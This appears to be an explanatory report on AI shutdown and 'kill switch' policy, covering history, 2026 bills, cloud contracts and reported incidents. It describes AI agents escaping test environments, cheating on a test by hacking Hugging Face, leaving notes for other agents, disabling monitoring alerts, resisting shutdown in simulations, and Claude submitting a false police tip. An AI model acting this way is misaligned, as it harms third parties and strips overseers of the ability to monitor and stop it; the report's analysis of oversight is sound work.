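This is good evidence because it includes a question from the president, an answer, and a directive on the same subject 15 months later. However, the account comes from a single source, the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. Later articles, including New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, repeat his version. *WarGames* brought the problem to the attention of a president who could order a response, but experts already knew about it. FindLaw, also drawing on Kaplan, notes that a few scientists had worried about such break-ins since the first days of ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that US intelligence was already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China.

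The general in the film wanted to unplug the computer, but Reagan asked about the boy who got in, so his officials worked on keeping intruders out rather than on switching computers off. Reagan's directive put the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, in charge of monitoring and securing the nation's information systems. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, civil libertarians in Congress objected to giving a spy agency that role at home, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 confined the NSA to military computers.

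The claim that a film helped prompt Biden's executive order on AI rests mostly on a remark by one aide. On October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed the order, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. The words "plenty more" suggest that Biden was worried before he watched it. The story also described scientists briefing him on what AI could do for physics and for forecasting extreme weather. Two days later, another Fortune article said the film's villain had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, but it quoted nothing stronger than Reed's remark.

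No account describes Biden asking his staff to check the plot, as Reagan did. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarizes the order as requiring large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety tests. Such reports could help officials recognize a dangerous model in time, but they give nobody the means to stop one. Even if the film frightened Biden, he did not ask for a way to shut a model down, which was the heroes' solution.

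### What prompted the proposals of 2026

The politicians who proposed kill switches in 2026 could cite real incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, and Lieu's office cited two events. OpenAI's agents had just escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in June the Commerce Department had used an export law to restrict two Anthropic models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the danger as "no longer theoretical". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) connected the bill to the same two events.

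California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also cited the Hugging Face hack when he ordered work on a verified kill switch that September, according to the CalMatters opinion piece *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026). In Britain that spring, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed an emergency power to shut down data centers. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, whose *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes him on coordinated cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

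Neither Lieu nor Moran mentioned a film or novel when they announced the bill. Their supporters used car metaphors instead. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted both hands on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had used the same image a month earlier, when he told the BBC that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

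The explicit references to fiction came from commentators, most of them hostile to the bill. A day after the bill appeared, Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) described it as a way to shut AI down if it "turns into Skynet". On July 29 a group of lawyers and technologists opened the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) with a scene of their own, in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of their servers. They wrote that scenarios like this had inspired the bill, and that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". The newspaper's news report, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, instead gave the OpenAI hack as the background.

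Films may still have shaped how lawmakers pictured that hack, but public statements can't show whether they did. A more practical criticism is that the bill doesn't fit the incident behind it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

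### The dispute over the phrase "kill switch"

Lieu calls his bill "a common sense idea", and much of the political value of "pulling the plug" is that it sounds like one. A legislator can understand a duty to be able to stop a machine without knowing what weights or instances are. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office did not give the wording of the question, so it is hard to tell how many would agree after hearing about the drawbacks. The bill is more complex than its name suggests. It also provides for slowing a system down before stopping it, reporting incidents and keeping forensic records.

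Critics object that the name hides the hard questions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that favors such a switch, lists as open questions how to design it in detail, who should control it and how to keep it from people seizing power illegitimately.

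The phrase "kill switch" also blurs the line between being able to stop a model and having the legal authority to do so. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein used it for the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, he argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it. The order was a legal instruction, and it worked because Anthropic had the technical means to obey and did so. Someone who reads a headline saying Washington has a kill switch could easily imagine a device in a government office.

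Some opponents of a mandatory switch also imagine a device. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* treats the switch as a backdoor, a weakness built in on purpose that attackers will find. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA encryption chip that gave the government guaranteed access to private messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The commentary concedes that the chip threatened secrecy, while a kill switch threatens availability. A larger difference is that a developer running a model on servers it rents can stop it there without planting anything in customers' systems. The objection has more force when agents run on customers' own machines, because a remote stop control there would be a tempting target.

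The idea of pulling the plug misleads most by suggesting that one action will end the danger everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off a model is a practical safeguard when it runs on known infrastructure, but distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If other systems have already acted on a model's output, the process can continue without the model.

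The British debate shows how this expectation can also count against a limited but useful power. The government rejected the kill-switch proposals in September 2026. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), summarizing a BBC report, says it did so because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. In Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, he calls a single country's switch unworkable without the cooperation of AI providers. That is a strong objection to a switch meant to stop a model worldwide, but a weaker one to an emergency power over a particular British data center, which could still matter if the harmful system were running there.

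## Deciding in time to switch a system off

Nine years after Turing's radio talk, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that an off switch is of little use to people who can't tell when to press it. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in the journal *Science*.

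### Wiener's condition and Samuel's reply

Wiener started from a belief he met among the general public, that nothing comes out of a machine which people have not put into it. Many took this to mean that people can step in at any time and change what a machine is doing. He thought they were wrong, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines work much faster than people.
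2. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, but understanding it may take them longer than the machine needs to finish.
3. To step in usefully, people need information about what is going on as well as some means of changing it.
4. So when a machine outpaces them, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The third step is the most important. Wiener illustrated it with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they receive no signals about the position of their limbs. Someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing is in much the same situation.

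Wiener stressed the speed of machines, but one of his examples hardly depends on it. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months late that he should have stopped production. The factory isn't clever or especially fast, and he could have closed it on any day of those six months. Wiener advised that if people cannot efficiently interrupt a machine, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

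Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener used as evidence, one that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He seems not to have changed his mind. Samuel (1981), commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on an older and milder paper of Wiener's, called it level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

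Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but Wiener's conclusion doesn't depend on their having one. The bottle factory has no will, and it does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's reply is more relevant to who is to blame when a machine does harm, a question that came under active debate in 2026.

### Weeks of warning at OpenAI

In the spring of that year, OpenAI was training and testing new models in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Agents running on those models got around the restrictions, and in July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were apparently trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test from OpenAI by finding the answers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rest come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which the programmer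 Simon Willison compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents on an internal service | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | In late May, one OpenAI team noticed notes and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and closed the gaps it knew of; testing later resumed |
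| July 8 | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI finished rebuilding the service |
| July 11–12 | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert went off, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
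| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its part |

Stopping the runs seems to have been easier than detecting the problem. OpenAI began stopping them on the day of the alert and mentions no difficulty in its account. But the alert came 54 days after the agents first reached the internet and eight days after they broke into Hugging Face. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' teams connected. Hugging Face had therefore ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. According to Willison, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

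Wiener's worry about speed fits one part of this story. The agents gained administrator control of several clusters, groups of machines that work together, less than 13 hours after first getting into Hugging Face's servers. A security team that took a night to confirm its suspicions would have been too late. The preceding weeks look more like the bottle factory. People had time to act, and some had seen what was going on, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant, and they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. It can't have helped that the test required agents to attack software, which made much alarming activity normal.

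OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company was judging its own improved system on an incident it had already studied. Even so, it suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem earlier by using tools that already existed.

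On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

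Bonta's position is close to Samuel's. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's findings partly support him. It reported that cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. This doesn't count against Wiener, because people can foresee an attack in general and still fail to notice it on the day.

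The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI, by its own claim, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In its August account, OpenAI credits an internal alert. Both versions are partly true, according to Willison's timeline. OpenAI discovered on its own that agents were loose in its network. It then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

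Another of Bonta's points may matter more for future incidents. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Better monitors would do little to support the first premise if the agents can turn them off.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

The second case was far smaller and took longer to find. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. As Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of the killings. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before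 that step.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the headline of Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

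An off switch could not have helped by October, because the task had presumably ended within minutes. Wiener had foreseen this too, writing that people might understand what a machine had done only "long after the task which they have been set has been completed". The police needed a prompt warning so that no detective would waste time on the tip. A framework that California's governor proposed in November would give companies 48 hours to report most safety incidents, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

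Only an automatic stop is useful against an action this quick. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into allowed and suspect. It is meant to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. It might still have missed the Philadelphia form, since the model was supposed to be on the web and did nothing that looked like an escape. Anthropic eventually took the much blunter step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

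### What counts as an emergency

People at OpenAI saw something odd in May but had no rule for deciding whether to act on it. A year before the attack, RAND had found the same gap across the industry. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reported that companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that experts did not agree on which warning signs to look for. Detection relied on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. The paper recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practice escalation protocols.

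OpenAI has since adopted a threshold of sorts. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, it expects the staff on call to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, instead of to more testing as it did in July. OpenAI says it aims to have fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases. But this is one company's rule for its own systems, and it doesn't cover when to call in anyone outside the company.

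There is still no shared definition of loss of control. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed existing definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) and found that they cover very different events. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which would probably include the Philadelphia form. A statement by researchers in Singapore requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and even the Hugging Face attack doesn't meet that standard. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to say how worrying that number is without knowing which definition it is based on.

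Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to cry wolf and will make the whole subject seem far-fetched. Their remedy is to grade events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. Plotting 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales gave them three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. They stay below the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.
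- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The Philadelphia tip was plainly a deviation. The Hugging Face attack was more serious but probably also a deviation, judging by the harm reported so far. These grades are useful for comparing incidents afterward, but less useful to the person on call during one. On July 11 nobody could have known how far the agents would get. A responder can still estimate persistence by checking whether the agent is still inside systems the company controls and whether it is gaining access to more. If an incident is getting harder to interrupt, that is a reason to stop the system early, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

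### False alarms against late action

A lower threshold for shutting systems down lets fewer real incidents continue but stops more harmless systems. The balance between these two errors depends on a few quantities, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a company's monitors raise 100 severe alarms a year, and 5 of them are real. Stopping the model costs $2 million in lost service each time. A real incident that runs for a full day does $100 million of damage, while an immediate stop prevents all of it. The company could stop the model at every alarm, investigate for 30 minutes first, or wait a day for certainty. Suppose investigating costs nothing and always shows whether the alarm is real.

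| Policy | Yearly cost if damage builds evenly over the day | Yearly cost if all damage comes in the first half hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at every alarm | $200 million | $200 million |
| Investigate for 30 minutes, then stop if the alarm is real | About $20 million | $510 million |
| Wait a day, then stop if the alarm is real | $510 million | $510 million |

Stopping at every alarm is better than waiting a day, even though 95 of the 100 stops are needless. It would remain better as long as more than about 2 alarms in 100 were real. The half-hour check is far better than either if the damage builds slowly, which is the argument for a rule like OpenAI's. If the damage comes at once, the check is useless and only an automatic stop will work. This is Wiener's point about time scales, expressed in terms of money.

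The example makes the policy of stopping every time look better than it would be in practice. After dozens of needless shutdowns, staff would start to look for reasons to ignore the next alarm, and managers would press them to raise the threshold. The example also assumes a limit on the damage. No such limit makes sense for Apollo's strict loss of control, and a company that took that possibility seriously would accept many more false alarms than this arithmetic allows.

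The cost of a stop matters as much as the quality of the alarm. If the company could cut the cost of each stop from $2 million to $200,000, stopping at every alarm would cost $20 million a year. That is about what the half-hour check costs at its best, and stopping at every alarm works however fast the damage comes.

### Who pays for a shutdown

The runs that OpenAI stopped in July served no customers, so stopping them set back its own research but left its products working. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI described the setback as significant. Still, a company can weigh such a setback fairly easily, because the people who decide are also the ones who bear it.

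Much of the harm from shutting down a model in public use falls on people other than its developer. If Anthropic withdrew Claude because of one dangerous agent, an insurer with a claims assistant built on the same model would lose it too, although that assistant had caused no problems. Late insurance payments would be a nuisance, but the consequences would be much worse at a hospital that relied on the model to decide which patients to see first. The generals in *WarGames* know what unplugging their computer would do, whereas a developer may not even know that such customers exist, particularly where a cloud provider sells the access. The people deciding on a shutdown could therefore badly underestimate the harm, or hold back for fear of harm that would never happen.

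Stix and colleagues recommend working some of this out before deployment. An organization would determine whether it is using the AI somewhere with high stakes, such as critical infrastructure or the military, and trace how a failure could spread to connected systems. They propose this to limit the harm from an AI that misbehaves, but the same exercise would show who would be harmed by turning it off.

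Shutting down a whole data center can harm people who have no connection to the model. Anthropic rents all the capacity of the Memphis data center, so the direct losses there would fall on Anthropic and its users. In a data center that many companies share, a shutdown could also take down a retailer's website or a payroll system. Stopping one account or one group of instances would spare the other companies, but an operator who hasn't located the harmful agent may have to choose between shutting down far more than the agent and shutting down nothing. Good monitoring therefore lets operators act earlier and with less disruption.

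Falling back to an earlier model is the obvious way to keep a service going. Customers get weaker answers for a while, but most would prefer that to no answers. The fallback has to be ready, with chips available to run it and customers' software tested against it. It must also be free of whatever went wrong with its successor, which the Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a less capable OpenAI model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data, so falling back from the research model to Sol would have reduced the danger without ending it.

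Restoring safeguards may work better than returning to an old model. OpenAI ran the July tests without many of the protections it applies to its public services. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. This is one company's result on one test, and the agents had not yet escaped. Still, restricting what a model may do once it has begun to misbehave could be a sensible first step, and it would disrupt customers much less than losing the service.

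### Preparing to stop

Several kinds of preparation make it less disruptive to switch an AI system off in time. Apollo advises giving a system only the permissions its task requires. This is usually meant to prevent harm, but it also means that less breaks when someone cuts the system off. Running risky experiments on separate machines has a similar effect, since staff can halt them without affecting anything else. Customers can also prepare. For example, an insurer that handles claims by hand for one afternoon every few months will find out which tasks its staff have forgotten how to do.

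Someone also needs clear permission to switch a system off. After the attack, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rules on restarting deserve as much attention as the rules on stopping. In early July, the company had a service that was already down and a security team already working on it, so keeping things switched off would have caused little extra disruption. It resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet. A restart rule might have required someone to explain the agents' earlier behavior before testing could resume.

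Somani and colleagues recommend regular training exercises, and these should include turning a system off. A drill shows whether the person on call has the right access, how long the fallback takes to start and which customers complain. A company that has never tried it can only guess how much disruption a shutdown would cause, and staff who have to guess during an emergency will be tempted to wait.

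## What developers and cloud providers can stop

When an AI system runs on machines its developer controls, stopping it is usually easier than deciding to stop it. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on the day of the July alert, and a month earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models worldwide. The second premise of the unplugging argument, that those who run the system can stop it, is therefore mostly true of the chatbots people use every day. It is less true when a cloud company resells the model, and even less so when a customer runs a private copy.

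### A model on the developer's own service

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can reject an API key, close an account, take away a tool, change which version answers or stop every instance.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Two days after finishing the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The full reversal took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid breaking anything else. That pace is reasonable for a faulty product but too slow to contain agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. A developer could presumably move faster if it accepted an outage instead of restoring a replacement.

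Closing accounts is more selective. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But a developer can only cut off customers it can identify, which was the problem with the Commerce Department's June order to exclude foreign nationals.

Revoking keys has a similar limit, because a developer can cancel only the keys it issued. OpenAI could not cancel the logins that its agents had stolen from Hugging Face.

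A developer can also leave a model running and restrict what it can reach. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in October, when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This has an advantage over monitoring because nobody has to recognize a harmful form before Claude submits it. But it limits research, since Anthropic now has to test web-browsing agents on imitation websites or not at all, and a model may behave differently on real ones.

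Cutting network access works only if the people in charge know which connections are open. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents that summer, an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched its own recent tests and found other setup errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

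Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones while it strengthened its defenses, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Axios reported that reassigned teams had to meet certain security criteria before returning to their previous work. OpenAI lacked this kind of restart rule in early July.

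Automatic stops are faster than any of this, but they depend on the monitor that triggers them. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, by running it ten times on 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, it missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only 8 of them every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the monitor may do better against ordinary misbehavior. Still, an automatic stop that relied on this monitor alone would often fail to trigger.

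The Jerusalem Post reported that, in simulated tests, some models from several developers interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them. This is another reason to keep the shutdown controls out of a model's reach.

### Copies on other companies' machines

Feldgoise and colleagues explain kill switches using the example of refineries and chemical plants, which have long had emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A refinery's owner normally controls both the sensors and the valves, but an AI developer often doesn't control the equivalent monitoring and shutdown systems once another company is serving its model.

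| Where the model or its work is running | What the developer can do alone | Who has to do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Stop instances, change versions, close accounts, remove tools | Usually nobody |
| A cloud provider's model service, such as Amazon Bedrock | Ask for the model's removal, withhold later versions | The cloud provider |
| A customer's private or classified network | Withhold later versions, enforce the license in court | The customer or its contractor |
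| Programs that an agent has started elsewhere | Cancel credentials that the developer issued | The owner of each machine |

Amazon's contract with its customers would probably not delay a model's removal from Bedrock. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, except when it has to deal with an emergency or comply with the law. The practical difficulty is coordination, because a developer that sells its model through three clouds needs a contact at each one who can be reached at night and has permission to act.

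Some cloud providers also have their own rights to the models they serve. An agreement announced in October 2025 lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032, and Microsoft serves them to its customers from its own data centers. If OpenAI wanted to withdraw a model that Microsoft considered safe, Microsoft might have both the ability and the right to keep it running.

### Claude at the Pentagon

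Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, produced an unusually detailed public record showing that a developer can do almost nothing to a private copy of its model.

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts as undisputed that Anthropic can neither watch nor stop a deployed model, as the company's lawyers had argued in April. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands a model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. It also cannot update the model the way other companies update their software, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one.

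The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's ban on certain military uses therefore depended entirely on the customer's promise to comply. If the Pentagon had broken that promise, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and might never have found out.

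A customer can have good reasons to want such a copy. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Controls that let a developer stop misuse can also stop legitimate work, and a military customer will worry about losing the model's help during an operation.

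In a memo of March 2, 2026, Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), part of his evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised the question of whether the company would make its software stop working. The California court found nothing in the government's records to explain how Anthropic could have done so, and the government later backed away from the claim that the company had hidden access.

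In the end, the customer, the federal government, cut off its own access to Claude without needing Anthropic's help. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked access at once, the Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems.

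The Pentagon gave itself much longer. Its chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, had reported that removal would probably take at least three months because staff would have to rearrange the data they fed into the models and check that the replacements worked. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude without its restrictions. The Pentagon could have disconnected Claude in an afternoon, but it had come to depend on the model and wanted a guarantee that its supplier had no kill switch.

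Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent uses it disliked (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It answered the argument that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing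 in November.

The two rulings disagree less about the technology than the headlines suggest. Anthropic cannot stop a copy of its model that the Pentagon is already running, but it can decide what the next version will be like and whether to supply one. That gives it a lot of influence over several years but is useless in an emergency. Even a deliberately altered version would first have to pass tests that the cloud providers and the Pentagon run without Anthropic's supervision.

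Controls built into chips could let developers stop private copies too. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorization, so withholding it would disable them. Axios notes that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against people who try to get around it. The Pentagon's reaction to a kill switch that didn't exist suggests that customers with the most sensitive private copies would also be the least likely to buy such chips.

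### What cloud contracts allow

A cloud provider can cut off any customer's machines without knowing anything about the software on them. The contract determines whether it is allowed to.

The AWS customer agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, lets the company suspend a customer immediately on giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm other customers' systems, could expose somebody to liability or could be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend a customer for a serious breach of contract, unpaid bills or insolvency. An AI agent that was breaking into hospitals from rented servers would meet several of these conditions, and AWS wouldn't have to show that an AI was responsible.

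Ending the contract normally takes longer. AWS can do so without giving a reason if it gives 30 days' notice. It can terminate immediately if the problem behind a suspension cannot be fixed, or if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days. It can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities".

Because the agreement says "requests", an official could ask AWS to drop a customer even if no law or binding order required it, and AWS would be free to agree. The official would need such a law or order to get a copy of the customer's weights, because AWS promises elsewhere in the agreement not to disclose a customer's content to a government without one.

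Other providers' standard terms differ mainly in how much warning they give. In 2024 Google Cloud gave customers who broke its usage rules 24 hours to correct the problem, but it could suspend them immediately to protect its own infrastructure or other customers. Microsoft agreed to suspend only as much of a service as was reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it had to act at once. AWS China, in its terms for the Ningxia region, gave customers two business days to remove unlawful or prohibited content before it would remove the content or suspend the service.

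The warning may not reach the people who need it, because many organizations buy cloud services through a reseller. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* lets AWS suspend the accounts immediately and requires it to notify only the reseller, which must then tell the customer. A hospital could lose a system before anyone had explained why.

A customer's data usually survives when a cloud provider cuts off the account. AWS's contract does not provide for deleting data when it suspends a customer. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the files for 30 days so that a customer who has paid can retrieve them, but it does not promise this if it terminates for cause. A version of the contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts* allows 90 days. If the files include the weights of a dangerous model, the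 same clause lets its owner move the model to another provider.

The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, few of which are public. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic provides for 90 days' notice, three times as long as AWS gives an ordinary customer. AWS's standard terms would let it suspend a customer immediately for some of the harms that Musk said would justify reclaiming his computers. Money may matter more than the wording of the contract. OpenAI committed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a supplier would want to be very sure of its evidence before suspending a customer that large.

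All of these powers are optional: AWS "may" suspend, and it breaks no promise to its customers if it doesn't. Customers, however, must immediately suspend any of their own users they learn are breaking the rules. AWS also excludes liability for the unavailability of its services, so it would probably owe little in damages for a mistaken suspension. This gives it legal room to act on weak evidence, but the contract gives third parties no right to make AWS act, however strong the evidence is.

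### Parler and an Israeli military unit

Two well-known cases show providers using these powers, although neither provider was trying to stop an AI model.

On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, that it would suspend the network's account the next night. Over the preceding weeks, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days to correct any breach. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She noted that Parler had not denied breaking the terms, and that the contract allowed Amazon to suspend it immediately.

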